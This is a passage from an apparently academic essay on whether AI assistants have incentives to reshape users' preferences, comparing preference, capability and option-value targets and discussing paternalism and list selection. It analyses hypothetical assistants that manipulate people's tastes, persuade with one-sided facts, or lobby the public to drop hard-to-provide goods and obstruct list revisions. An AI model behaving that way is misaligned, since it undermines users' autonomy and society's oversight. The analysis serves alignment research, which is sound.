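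The incentive to change what people want is strongest when their options are poorest, because the gain from persuasion equals the change in probability multiplied by the difference in how well the menu serves the two tastes. If both schools were open, the menu would be worth 1 whichever school the student wanted, so persuading her would gain nothing.

Three changes to the formula remove it in this example:

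| How the adviser values the menu | Business school only | After persuasion | With an art school added | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probabilities | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | Rewards persuasion |
| Probabilities fixed at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Ignores genuine changes in taste |
| Every taste on a list counts equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Gives rare tastes as much weight as common ones |
| Only the worst-served taste counts | 0 | 0 | 1 | Lets one unlikely taste decide |

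Fixed probabilities go out of date. Suppose students' tastes shift without the adviser's influence until nine in ten want to study art. If she were planning a new town with only one school, she would still think the two kinds of school equally good. She could instead use the tastes students would have had without her, but she would have to estimate them. This approach also fails in Derek's case. Carroll and colleagues find that an assistant using the preferences he would have had without it still urges him to become a poet, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone.

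Heitzig and Potham count every possible goal equally, so their assistant gains nothing by changing which goal a person has. When they estimate how well that person could attain a goal, they also average over the goals other people might have, so the assistant gains nothing by changing a neighbour's goals either. However, this means the assistant must ignore useful evidence about what people want. If Nadia's neighbour has announced that he wants to block her driveway, the assistant still plans as if he were equally likely to have any of his possible goals.

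The incentive to change what a person wants returns if the assistant gives more weight to the goals she seems to have, even if it does so gradually. Suppose she can certainly attain one of two goals and cannot attain the other. If the assistant persuades her to pursue the attainable one, and its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, her measured power rises from −1 bit to about −0.15 bits.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that equal treatment also makes the list itself worth manipulating. They hope to derive possible goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. Assistants that influence what many people say they want could therefore influence the lists that later assistants use. Heitzig and Potham's alternative is to count every possible state of the world as a goal. This makes the list harder to manipulate, but it gives trivial differences, such as the colour of an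 art school's door, the same standing as important ones.

The worst-case rule gives the adviser no credit for making a taste less common. But she could still gain by eliminating the taste entirely, unless someone fixed the set of tastes in advance. The rule is also very cautious. A cook who followed it would serve only soup, worth 0.7 to everyone, rather than only steak, worth 1 to ninety-nine diners and 0 to the hundredth.

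Changing someone's tastes may still be kind when her options cannot improve. A violinist who has permanently lost the use of a hand may be grateful to a friend who interests her in composing. But under the option-value formula, the friend would score just as well if her hand could be treated and he never mentioned the treatment.

### Governing the influence itself

If every useful target leaves some reason to influence people, a designer could limit the influence directly. Kanwal and Tran take this approach in *Constructive Alignment*. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and often good, so they ask how preferences should be allowed to develop. Their system tries to improve an estimate of a person's well-being, which includes both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, but it may use only policies that meet certain conditions.

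Their model tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences and divides preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also separates what the AI system does from how it presents information and options, since designers usually control the presentation. The requirements in the table come from Kanwal and Tran, but the last column does not.

| Condition | Requirement | How a system could meet it badly |
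|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among the person's wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit | Weaken the values that get in the way |
| Reflective endorsement | By her preferences at the end, she is not too dissatisfied with what happened | Turn her into someone who approves |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to those she would have had under a baseline policy | Use a convenient baseline |
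| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences do not increase on average | Persuade her with true but one-sided facts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her future options | Become confident too soon |

The conditions work better together than separately. Reflective endorsement would protect Derek, who ends up hating the poet's life, but not Bob, who ends up glad to be a conspiracy theorist. Epistemic integrity would protect Bob because it forbids the system to tell him falsehoods. It would also stop a system from frightening Charlie with exaggerated claims about dehydration.

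Paul's case is harder because he could become a contented banker without believing anything false, and his wants and values would again agree. Only the bounded influence condition might keep an adviser from steering him to business school, and whether it does depends on how much influence the designer allows. The conditions therefore work better against deception than against an honest change of values.

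Bounded influence also needs a better formula. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how much Paul loves art. Kanwal and Tran add up the gap between Paul's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline at every step, and the total must stay within a budget. If the system lowers the number by 0.2 at the first of ten steps and it stays there, this adds 2.0 to the total. The same change at the last step adds only 0.2, so a system could use much less of its budget by waiting.

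A second limit is meant to control how fast preferences change. As written, it caps the same gap at every step, so it limits how far Paul can ever move from the baseline, however slowly he moves. Both limits also compare average preferences. A system equally likely to push Bob toward either of two opposite extremes could leave the average unchanged and appear to have no influence. A designer could fix these faults by measuring the change at each step and comparing the whole range of likely outcomes.

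Choosing the baseline is more difficult. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some systems and a human tutor for educational ones. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's preferences are already developing under addiction, discrimination or violence, because protecting her agency may require changing how those preferences develop. With a budget of zero and inaction as the baseline, the condition comes close to the no-influence rule, which Carroll and colleagues found usually permits only inaction. A larger budget lets the system help more, but someone has to decide how large it should be.

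Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch. They leave open how to represent the different kinds of preference, how to measure conflict and regret, and where to set the limits. They give no formula for the last of their five conditions and report no test of a system that follows them. They say the conditions are only one possible set, and a system with little lasting influence may not need them. Their approach is compatible with a fixed target, since an assistant could try to expand capabilities and still face limits on how it changes people.

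### What experiments have measured

How much these incentives matter depends on how far AI systems can change what people want. In a January 2026 workshop paper, Kanwal and Tran rely mostly on experiments with older online platforms for evidence. In one, researchers altered the Facebook feeds of 689,003 people and found shifts in the emotions they expressed. In another, people randomly assigned to give up Facebook before the 2018 American election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

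These results are good reasons to think that software affects people on a large scale, but neither measures preferences directly. Someone can write gloomier posts without wanting anything different from life. Political polarisation is closer to a preference, but giving up Facebook changes many things at once, including how people spend their evenings, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of Facebook's ranking system.

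In the most recent evidence Kanwal and Tran describe, access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work less diverse as a whole. People's tastes may have converged, or people may only have accepted similar suggestions from the same tool. None of the experiments Kanwal and Tran describe measures what users want before and after they use an AI assistant. Carroll and colleagues cite chatbots' flattery and recommender systems' clickbait as documented cases of undesirable influence that fit their theory. These cases make the incentive more credible, but they don't show how large or lasting any change in preferences is.

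### A fair comparison of the targets

An experiment could compare the targets by giving people assistants that differ only in what they aim at. Volunteers would use an assistant for three months to choose evening classes. Researchers would train copies of the same model on five targets: current satisfaction, classes completed, capabilities, option value with current probabilities, and option value with fixed probabilities. A sixth group would get a plain catalogue. Its members' tastes would also change over the three months, so researchers could measure each assistant's influence against that baseline.

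The researchers should also make one popular subject unavailable to a random half of each group. If the analysis of option value is right, the assistant that uses current probabilities will steer people toward the remaining subjects mainly when the popular one is missing, and the assistant that uses fixed probabilities will not. The assistant that counts completed classes is expected to promote the classes people are likely to finish, whether or not the popular subject is missing.

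Someone other than the assistant would have to ask people what they want, in more than one wording, before the study, during it and some months after it ends. The later interviews would show whether any change lasted after people stopped using the assistant. To separate changes in belief from changes in preference, the interviewers could correct people's factual mistakes about the classes and then ask again. If a person's interest in accounting disappears once she learns what accountants earn, the assistant changed her beliefs more than her values.

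No single measure of success would be fair, because each assistant would do well by its own target. The researchers should report how each group fared by its members' initial preferences, by their later preferences, and by the skills and options they gained. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who want a given subject, they would need about 390 people in each group. Splitting all six groups by whether the popular subject was available would make twelve groups, or nearly 4,700 people. A simulation in which the researchers know exactly how preferences change would be a cheaper first step, and it could show whether training on each target produces the predicted influence.

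## Is it paternalistic to serve goods people do not want?

An agent with a fixed target may have little reason to change what people want, but it can still act against their wishes, which critics call paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choices without her consent for her own good. A ban on coal fires also overrides people's choices, but it isn't paternalistic if its purpose is to protect their neighbours' lungs.

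Critics use "paternalistic" for three different things. An agent may impose a functioning, as a prison doctor does by force-feeding a hunger striker. It may withhold the help a person asks for and offer something it considers better for her. Or it may judge that her life is going badly but leave her alone.

Only the first is always an interference. Scanlon's best-known example of the second is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that the man's claim to help with the monument is as strong as a claim to help getting enough to eat. Officials who turn him down may be saving the money for people who need it more. Their refusal is paternalistic only if they would have paid for the monument had they not thought he ought to eat. An example of the third is telling a recluse that his life lacks friendship, which takes nothing from him. He may still find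 it disrespectful, and he has a practical reason to object if the government uses such judgements to decide which services to fund.

| Target | Could it lead an agent to impose something? | Could it lead an agent to withhold help? | Could it rate her life badly against her own view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | No | No | No |
| Past or idealised preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functionings on a list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
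| Capabilities | Mainly when her choice would destroy later capabilities | Yes | It could rate her opportunities badly, but not her use of them |
| Open options | Yes, if she wants to close an option for good | Yes, if she wants help with a commitment | It could rate her options badly, but not her choice among them |

The second row matters because defenders of preferences often accuse other views of paternalism, but serving preferences can seem paternalistic too. Suppose Alice's assistant refuses to order fast food because she once told it to refuse. It is serving one of her preferences, but she may still feel that it is treating her like a child.

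### Offering without forcing

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should normally aim at capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. On this account, a policy is paternalistic only to the extent that it makes people use the opportunities it gives them.

Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, argues that capability theorists have not settled how capabilities relate to functionings, because they have two conflicting concerns. They emphasise capabilities to avoid paternalism, but their wish to avoid fetishism, the mistake of valuing a means as if it mattered in itself, leads them to focus again on what people actually do.

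If a council values a public swimming pool only because swimming is good for people, the pool is a failure when hardly anyone uses it, and the council has a reason to get residents into the water. Carter proposes to solve this by valuing freedom independently of the particular things people are free to do. The unused pool then has some value, and so does the freedom to stay at home. He claims that only this account removes all traces of paternalism from the capability approach, and that any reasons for rejecting the account must come from outside the approach.

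*Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* examines a related argument by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, for theories on which goods benefit people only if they endorse them. She holds that the best way to promote endorsement is to give people the freedom both to attain valuable things and to forgo well-being. Both arguments support keeping swimming voluntary. But on Carter's argument, a second brand of washing liquid also has some value, so a council that can't afford everything still has to decide which freedoms matter more.

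Nussbaum accepts exceptions. She would require children to go to school rather than merely offer them places, since children who stay away will lack many capabilities as adults. A six-year-old has no considered plan of life, but her parents may have one for her, which compulsory schooling can override. Nussbaum also makes an exception for dignity. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can pay back to be treated with respect or keep and be humiliated. Both options would be open, but she thinks the government should just treat people with respect.

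Health and safety rules are harder to assess. A government could give shoppers one more option by allowing shops to sell contaminated sausages with an accurate label. Most shoppers would probably rather have a regulator ban such food than read every label, so a ban serves a preference they already have. That defence is weaker for a law requiring motorcycle helmets, because many riders know the risk and still want to ride without a helmet to feel the wind.

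The capability reply is least convincing when a choice destroys later capabilities. Suppose a thirty-year-old wants to take up a dangerous sport. An agent estimates that the sport would add 1 point a year to her capabilities for ten years, with a 5% chance of an injury that would then reduce them by 8 points a year for thirty years. The expected loss is 0.05 × 8 × 30 = 12 points, which exceeds the gain of 10. An agent that adds up her capabilities over time therefore has a reason to stop her, even though it would respect a decision never to use her legs for sport.

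A capability theorist can answer that control over one's own life is also a capability, and that stopping her would damage it. If the damage exceeds 2 points, the agent should leave her alone. This answer is sensible, but it makes her freedom depend on how much weight somebody gives it.

Limited budgets can raise concerns about paternalism even when nobody has to use what is provided. Suppose a town can afford a clinic or a theatre, but not both. If it chooses the clinic, residents can stay away, but those who wanted a theatre will not get one and will still have paid their share. *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* (Deneulin, 2002) argues that policies of this kind cannot avoid promoting one conception of the human good, which philosophers call perfectionism.

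The town's budget supports her view, at least where the alternatives serve different ways of life. But perfectionism is not always paternalistic. Officials who choose the clinic because a hundred residents urgently need it are treating those residents fairly. The charge of paternalism is justified if they choose it because they think theatre-lovers would be better off caring more about their health.

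### Who decides what people have reason to value

Sen speaks of the lives people "have reason to value", and Sugden objects to the word "reason". He bases his criticism on a comparison of Sen with John Stuart Mill, who linked a person's well-being to her freedom to act on her own desires, whatever they are. As Qizilbash (2011) explains in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, Sugden fears that society or theorists will apply Sen's approach by judging what is best for people and may restrict their liberty on that basis. For example, an official could tell a person who badly wants to go to the theatre that she has no good reason to want it.

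Sugden, arguing for his opportunity criterion, answers a critic who says that merely wanting something is not a reason for getting it. He thinks the demand for reasons is misplaced, because a theorist looking for proposals that each citizen can value from her own point of view need only ask whether people value something and whether anyone can state that value coherently.

That is a good answer to a critic who wants to correct what people buy for themselves. It less clearly settles how to spend public money, because a taxpayer may want reasons before she pays for somebody else's desires, and that wish is also part of her point of view.

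Qizilbash replies that how strong Sugden's criticism is depends on how we read Sen. It succeeds against a narrow reading of the capability approach, but Sen himself criticises that version for leaving too little room for liberty. The criticism is weaker against a broad reading. Sen has also said that capabilities are not all that matters for justice. For example, women tend to live longer than men who receive similar care, so equalising people's chances of a long life might mean giving women less care, which Sen regards as plainly unfair.

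Qizilbash adds that Nussbaum's approach follows Mill in leaving people free to act on any desire, provided they don't harm others. This addresses the fear that letting someone judge people's reasons will restrict their liberty. But the man who wants his monument could still object, because a government could let everyone build monuments and still pay only for clinics.

### The Kaplow and Shavell theorem

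Economists have a formal version of the complaint. They call a standard for judging policies welfarist if it depends only on people's utilities, the numbers that represent how well each situation satisfies their preferences. According to the Pareto principle, one situation is better than another if everyone strictly prefers it. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) prove in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that any non-welfarist standard must sometimes conflict with this principle.

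The proof makes two assumptions. There must be some good, such as money, that everyone would like more of. And the standard must be continuous in that good, which means that a small enough change in how much people have can change the standard's score only slightly. The argument then takes four steps:

1. If a standard does not depend only on utilities, there are two situations, A and B, that give every person the same utility but receive different scores. Call the one with the higher score A.
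2. Improve B slightly by giving everyone a little more money. Call the result B+.
3. Everyone prefers B+ to B and is indifferent between A and B, so everyone prefers B+ to A.
4. Because the standard is continuous, we can make the extra money small enough that B+ still scores lower than A. The standard therefore ranks A above B+, although everyone prefers B+.

If every resident of the town is indifferent between the clinic and the theatre, but the theatre is cheaper and leaves £20 for each of them, they all prefer the theatre with the payment. Suppose a standard that counts health separately gives the clinic 60 points, the theatre 50, and a tenth of a point for each pound that every resident receives. The theatre with the payment then scores only 52, and the clinic ranks higher until the payment reaches £100 each.

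The same thing can happen with opportunities. Suppose a town has a second college that nobody would ever attend, and the residents don't care whether it exists. Under a standard that values the range of careers open to them, closing it is a loss. If closing it would save each resident a pound, they will all want it closed, but for a small enough saving the standard will require keeping it open. In a later article with the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) say their result means that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must reject several views, including the view that policy should focus on capabilities.

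Objective list theorists have always accepted that people may want what is worse for them. The theorem shows that officials who use such a list can't always defend an unpopular decision as fair to somebody else, because in the cases it covers everyone would prefer the alternative. It doesn't show that these cases are common or serious. For example, a standard that put the clinic one point ahead would have rejected only payments of up to £10.

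### Replies to the theorem

The 2004 article replies to a 2003 comment by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang. They accept the result for a society in which each person has one fixed set of preferences. But they point out that welfarism, as social choice theorists understand it, also requires the same formula for combining utilities whatever people's preferences are. A government could use only utilities within each society and still choose its formula based on other information, for example by giving the worst-off more weight in a country with a history of slavery. The proof would need stronger assumptions to rule this out.

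Kaplow and Shavell agree but call the point irrelevant to their purpose. Someone who thinks punishment should fit the crime wants this information to count within a society, and would not be satisfied with a rule that used it only to choose a formula. That seems right, and it applies equally to people who care about capabilities.

Another reply is to give up continuity. A government could follow people's preferences whenever they all agree and consult a list only to break exact ties. This would satisfy the Pareto principle, but the list would hardly matter. The government would choose the clinic if everyone was indifferent between it and the theatre, but would choose the theatre if everyone preferred it even slightly.

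One can also reject the Pareto principle itself, because people may agree for bad reasons. Two duellists may both prefer to fight because each is certain he will win. They can't both be right, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is good for them. A defender of the theorem can restate it in terms of informed preferences, so that the duel is no longer a counterexample. This reply works less well for people who have learned to want little, since some of them are not mistaken about any fact. A capability theorist may reasonably say that going without schooling would not be good even if a whole village agreed to it.

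The last reply depends on what "utility" means. In the theorem, it stands for preferences. If we use it instead for how well people's lives go according to a list of goods, a standard that depends only on how well each life goes can satisfy a similar principle, that a policy is better if it makes everyone's life go better. But the standard can't guarantee that people will like the policy.

### Unanimity before and after a change

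The comment by Fleurbaey and colleagues raises a point that matters more when preferences change. The proof holds everyone's preferences fixed while comparing A with B+. A policy that alters what people want replaces one set of preferences with another, and "everyone prefers it" may be true under only one of them.

Suppose a city council closes the centre to cars although every resident opposes it. The residents come to enjoy walking and cycling there, and two years later they all oppose letting the cars back. No ranking of the centre with and without cars can agree with both their earlier and later preferences. The frozen standard, which uses their initial preferences, conflicts with what they all want later. A standard that follows their final preferences has the same problem before the closure, when they all want to keep the cars.

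The theorem therefore gives no reason to favour preference satisfaction in a case like this, or in Paul's. Paul is the only person whose life is in question, so whatever he prefers at a given time is preferred unanimously. But as an artist he would prefer art and as a banker he would prefer banking, so a preference-based target has to overrule one of these preferences, just as a list of goods does.

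The council could require agreement at both dates, but then the principle will not apply to any of the cases in dispute.

If we require possible selves to agree, we get the circle in Bykvist's three cities when only the women living in the two cities being compared may vote. If all three women vote on every pair, they don't agree on any pair.

The theorem still counts against lists when a person's selves agree. Paul the artist and Paul the banker might both be indifferent between a flat by a park and a flat by the shops, while a list that includes health favours the one by the park. If the flat by the shops costs £5 a month less, both selves will prefer it, but an adviser who gives health enough weight will still choose the flat by the park. An adviser who used a weighted average of the two selves' preferences would never do this, provided each self had some weight. This is an advantage of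 relying on preferences for ordinary purchases like this one.

### Promoting what people see as good for them

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius offer a reason to defer to people that doesn't depend on a theory of well-being. In *Well-Being Policy* (2015) they defend pragmatic subjectivism, the view that policies meant to improve people's well-being should promote what those people see as good for them. The view is pragmatic because it is a rule for policy, so an official can follow it while privately believing that hedonism or an objective list theory is true, just as a doctor can respect a refusal of treatment that she thinks is a mistake.

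Haybron and Tiberius base the rule on respect for persons. A government that designed a programme around its own idea of a good life would treat citizens' views of their own lives as irrelevant, even if its idea was correct. The rule also differs from simply satisfying preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but consider health much more important to her life, and a policy that helps her stop can serve what she sees as good for her.

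This answers the first two forms of the charge fairly well. It also lets a government use a list if the people it serves accept what is on it. The main difficulty is that a woman who has adapted to deprivation may sincerely think her life lacks nothing. An official could still argue for schools or clinics on grounds of justice, but could no longer say that they serve the woman's own good as the woman sees it.

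Pragmatic subjectivism helps less with Paul. It implies that an adviser should support his painting now and his banking later, if he becomes a banker, but it does not directly settle whether she may encourage the change. One could extend the argument from respect and say that she owes it to Paul as he is now not to try to change his values without his knowledge. That would still allow an honest conversation about money.

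### Assistance, paternalism and domination by AI systems

For AI systems, the most detailed attempt to separate help from interference is London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023). It starts from Sen's capability set and adds two standards for judging that set.

London and Heidari judge the lives available to a person by two standards. The first is a minimum level for each of Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. The available lives that meet all the minimums make up the person's real freedom. The second standard is the person's own values, which give each life a separate score for each of her goals, such as family and career. London and Heidari provide no way to add the scores together, because some people deny that everything in life has a common measure. A life is maximal if no other available life is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

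They then state two conditions that any interaction with a person must meet:

- **Condition 1:** if she had at least one life available that met all the minimums, she still has one.
- **Condition 2:** for every maximal life she had before, she still has a life that is at least as good for each of her goals.

London and Heidari discuss an older woman whose child buys a system to monitor her. She cares about privacy and safety. The scores below, which run from 0 to 10, are invented to show how the conditions apply.

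| Way of living | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with no device | 9 | 5 |
| With a camera that reports to her child | 3 | 8 |
| With an alarm that only she can set off | 9 | 7 |

At first she can choose between the camera and no device. Both are maximal, since one gives her more safety and the other more privacy. If her child makes the camera compulsory, no remaining life has a privacy score of 9, so Condition 2 fails, however much safer she is. Offering the alarm, by contrast, counts as assistance, because it matches her present life on privacy and improves her safety.

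London and Heidari reserve the word "assistance" for meaningful benefits, which improve either a person's real freedom or her ability to pursue her own plans. A smart speaker that saves her from reaching for her phone usually gives her only a weak benefit. They also argue that society is not always entitled to force people up to the minimums. If someone works very long hours because she finds her job fulfilling, and she really could take time off, respect for her plans is a reason not to make her rest.

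Some paternalism passes their test. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, a man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and his friend drags him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because it meets four requirements:

1. The friend knows what the man would choose, given his own values, if he were thinking clearly.
2. The man is unaware of a fact that would change his choice.
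3. There is no time to tell him.
4. The burden on him is no greater than the risk he avoids. Stopping the whole train would fail this requirement.

Paternalism is unjustified if any of these conditions is not met. The child with the camera fails at least one of the first and third, because the child either misjudged what the mother values or could have talked to her.

London and Heidari's examples of justified paternalism by software include a program that stops its owner from sending messages while drunk and one that cuts off calls from swindlers. They stress that the owner installs such programs herself. Since she has consented, using them is closer to self-constraint than to paternalism as defined above. A car that brakes for a distracted driver is more like the friend at the station. Because a system's estimate of someone's values will often be wrong, London and Heidari don't conclude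 that designers should make AI systems paternalistic.

The model also describes other ways of failing a person:

| Failure | What makes it different | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Someone threatens to make her worse off, with no right to do so | A hiring platform demands private data from people who can't find work without it |
| Deception | Someone controls what she knows so that she chooses what he wants | A monitoring device hides how much it records |
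| Exploitation | Someone uses her for another's material gain | A social media company profits from use that harms her health |

Domination is the most general failure, and London and Heidari treat unjustified paternalism and exploitation as forms of it. Someone dominates a person when he has enough power over her information or circumstances that she will choose whatever he wants her to, whether or not it fits her values. By this definition, a company whose assistant gives excellent advice might still dominate the assistant's users if they would follow bad advice just as readily.

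Condition 2 seems too strict as written. If two violinists want the same seat in an orchestra, hiring either one takes away a life that the other may value most, with nothing as good in its place. The orchestra could then avoid acting wrongly only by leaving the seat empty, which would disappoint both. London and Heidari say they don't currently intend anyone to turn the model into code and check compliance automatically, and cases like this are a good reason for caution.

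For people like Paul, the more important limit is that the model treats a person's values as fixed, which London and Heidari acknowledge and leave to later work. An assistant could spend a year persuading Paul to love banking without telling him anything false or closing any art school to him. His capability set would not change, so both conditions would hold. In the station example, the friend knew where the man wanted to go. If the conversation on the platform had made the man want to go downtown, the friend would have had no grounds for pulling him off the train, even if the friend had started the conversation for that purpose.

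## Which list, chosen by whom, with what weights?

London and Heidari took the minimum levels in their model from Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. With a different list, they would have had to reject some of the lives they now accept. Anyone who aims at goods or capabilities has to choose a list and decide how much each item counts, then defend both choices to people who would have chosen differently.

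### Three lists

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, asks what people must be able to do and be to live with human dignity. Finnis asks which goods are worth pursuing for their own sake. Rawls asks what citizens need no matter what they want from life. The table arranges their answers by subject.

| Subject | Nussbaum's central capabilities | Finnis's basic goods | Rawls's primary goods |
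|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and health | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity | Life | None |
| Thought and experience | Senses, imagination and thought | Knowledge; aesthetic experience | Freedom of thought, as a basic liberty |
| Directing one's own life | Practical reason | Practical reasonableness | Free choice of occupation; freedom of movement |
| Other people | Emotions; affiliation | Friendship | Freedom of association, as a basic liberty |
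| Self-respect | Included in affiliation | None | Social bases of self-respect |
| Religion | Freedom of religion, included in other items | Religion | Liberty of conscience, as a basic liberty |
| Play | Play | Play | None |
| Nature | Other species | None | None |
| Power and property | Control over one's environment | None | Political liberties; powers of office; income and wealth |

All three lists cover religion and running one's own life. Finnis lists religion itself as a good, Nussbaum lists the ability to practise a religion, and Rawls lists a liberty that protects believers and unbelievers alike.

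Each list leaves out something important. Finnis leaves out political power, so a person could have all seven of his goods under a kindly dictator. Rawls leaves out health, so he would treat the two people in Sen's wheelchair example as equally well off. Nussbaum leaves out achievement and happiness, so someone could have all ten capabilities and be miserable.

Lists of capabilities also include little about how people come to have their opportunities. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, imagines Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom.

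The choice of list affects what an adviser should tell Paul. By Rawls's list, he would be better off as a banker, since he would have the same liberties and more money. Finnis's list includes aesthetic experience, which Paul may have more of as an artist, but Finnis thinks the basic goods have no common measure, so the adviser couldn't add them up. By Nussbaum's list, neither life need be worse, because an artist and a banker can both have all ten capabilities. She designed her list for a theory of basic social justice, as she explains in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), so we shouldn't expect it to show which career is better.

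### Philosophers or the public

Sen is willing to name important capabilities, such as being well nourished, moving around and taking part in public life, but he objects to theorists fixing one "cemented" list for every society without public discussion. He argues that the right list depends on its purpose, because people assess capabilities for purposes as different as measuring poverty and defining human rights (Sen 2004, *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*). An agency measuring hunger during a drought, for example, does not need to ask about play. He also argues that citizens should help decide what matters and be able to change their minds as they learn more.

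Nussbaum replies that Sen can't promote freedom without saying which freedoms matter, because freedoms conflict. If rich people are free to make large campaign donations, other people's votes are worth less. If factories are free to pollute, their neighbours lose the freedom to enjoy clean air. She thinks Sen writes as if health, education and political liberty were non-negotiable, but leaves their status unclear by refusing to endorse a list.

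The two are closer than this exchange suggests. Nussbaum calls her list open-ended and has revised it, although, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, some philosophers have treated it as definitive. She words the items abstractly so that each country can work out the details. For example, she thinks Germany may reasonably restrict speech more than the United States does. She would use the list to persuade governments, and would support sanctions only in response to very grave crimes.

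Nussbaum and Sen still disagree about how to respond when a public considers an item and rejects it. If a majority decides that wives need no legal protection from their husbands, Nussbaum can say that the majority has left out something justice requires. Sen can say that the discussion was defective, perhaps because wives had no voice in it or because nobody listened to foreign critics. He holds that public reasoning should not stop at national borders. But if the discussion was fair and open by any reasonable standard, he must either accept the result or appeal to something besides the discussion.

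Jansson (2015) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that Sen's procedure is also not neutral about values, because Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about it. A community that settles questions about what to value by scripture or by asking its elders would have to accept a different way of deciding before it could take part.

In *Making Capability Lists* (2011), Rutger Claassen argues that philosophers who write such lists do not bypass democracy, and that their position respects it more than the rival view does. He adds that philosophers may attract more political criticism by tying their lists to actual public debates. This may be because voters can ignore a philosopher's argument, but a researcher who claims to report what the public values seems to speak for them.

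Claassen's own principle for choosing capabilities gives priority to those people need for "navigational agency", according to *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* in Liberal Currents. On this view, people always live within social practices and should be able to find their own way among them. This would suit Paul, who may need to leave art for banking or go back to art. But a nun who means to keep one role for life might ask why the ability to change roles should determine what everyone is owed.

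In *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, Byskov (2017) thinks the division between philosophers and democrats makes the capability approach harder to put into practice. In his view, the philosophers overestimate how much theory selecting capabilities requires, while the democrats could learn from the problems philosophers raise. He recommends using philosophy to improve democratic procedures. For example, a philosopher could warn the organisers of a public consultation that people who have adapted to deprivation may not mention what they lack.

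### Rules and interviews

Ingrid Robeyns sets out rules for making a list rather than proposing one herself. Researchers should state their list openly, explain how they arrived at it and fit its level of detail to its purpose. They should also draw up an ideal list before cutting it down to what they can measure with their data, so that readers can see what they dropped. These rules make a bad list easier to criticise, but two teams could follow all of them and still disagree about whether play belongs on the list.

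The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit added some items to Nussbaum's list and interviewed disadvantaged people, and those who provided services to them, about it in Britain and Israel. The interviewees gave particular importance to life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and the use of one's senses, imagination and thought.

Interviews of this kind can correct a theorist who has never been poor. Starting with a philosopher's list also helps when people have adapted to deprivation, because an interviewer can ask a hungry widow about nourishment even if she would not have raised it. But the starting list may influence the answers, and someone still has to decide what to do when most interviewees dismiss an item.

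### When the list changes

A list that the public chooses will change when the public changes its mind, so it can fail the stability test much as preferences do. A frozen list is stable but preserves the mistakes of those who wrote it. Nussbaum notes that most societies have treated sex with an unwilling wife as a husband's right. A government that froze its list when nearly everyone held that view might still give wives no protection from marital rape.

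For some decisions, it is enough that the list changes more slowly than a person's preferences. Suppose a government revises its list every 25 years and Paul takes five years to turn from an artist into a banker. If the timing is random, the chance of a revision during those five years is only one in five, so his adviser can usually judge both careers by the same list. But a planner deciding whether to flood a valley for a century should expect about four revisions.

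Revising the list slowly and publicly also weakens an assistant's incentive to influence what people want. An assistant that changes Paul's mind has changed one vote among millions, and the list stays the same. The incentive is stronger for a company whose assistants talk to a third of the voters. If those assistants are always scored against the current list, they could raise their score by persuading the public to drop whatever is hardest to provide.

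A designer could prevent this by using today's list to score all future years. The assistants would then gain nothing from an easier list, but they would have a reason to obstruct any revision that might redirect their work. Scoring them only until the next revision would weaken both incentives but encourage short-term thinking. As the revision approached, an assistant advising a school system might recommend cutting teacher training, because most of the training's benefits would come after the scoring ended.

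A list can change in meaning even if its wording stays fixed. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, point out that technology can alter how people understand a capability. Their example is social media, which has influenced how people think about relationships and therefore what they count as affiliation. Officials who keep "affiliation" on their list could eventually apply it to different relationships, for example by counting online followers as friends.

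One precaution is to make items easier to add than to remove. Ratti and Graves interpret Nussbaum's approach in roughly this way. On their reading, her list can grow, but removing any of its ten items would violate human dignity. This rule protects people who might lose a vote about their own entitlements. But it would also protect a mistaken item, and a list that only grows becomes harder to use because each new item must be weighed against the others.

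### How much each item counts

Sen observes that people who agree on a list still have to decide how much each item matters. The invented scores for Paul's two careers show how much the result depends on these weights. With equal weights, the banker's life scored higher, 0.725 to 0.50. The table keeps the same scores but gives more weight to relationships and divides the remaining weight equally among health, income and achievement.

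| Weight of relationships | Weight of each other good | Artist's life | Banker's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

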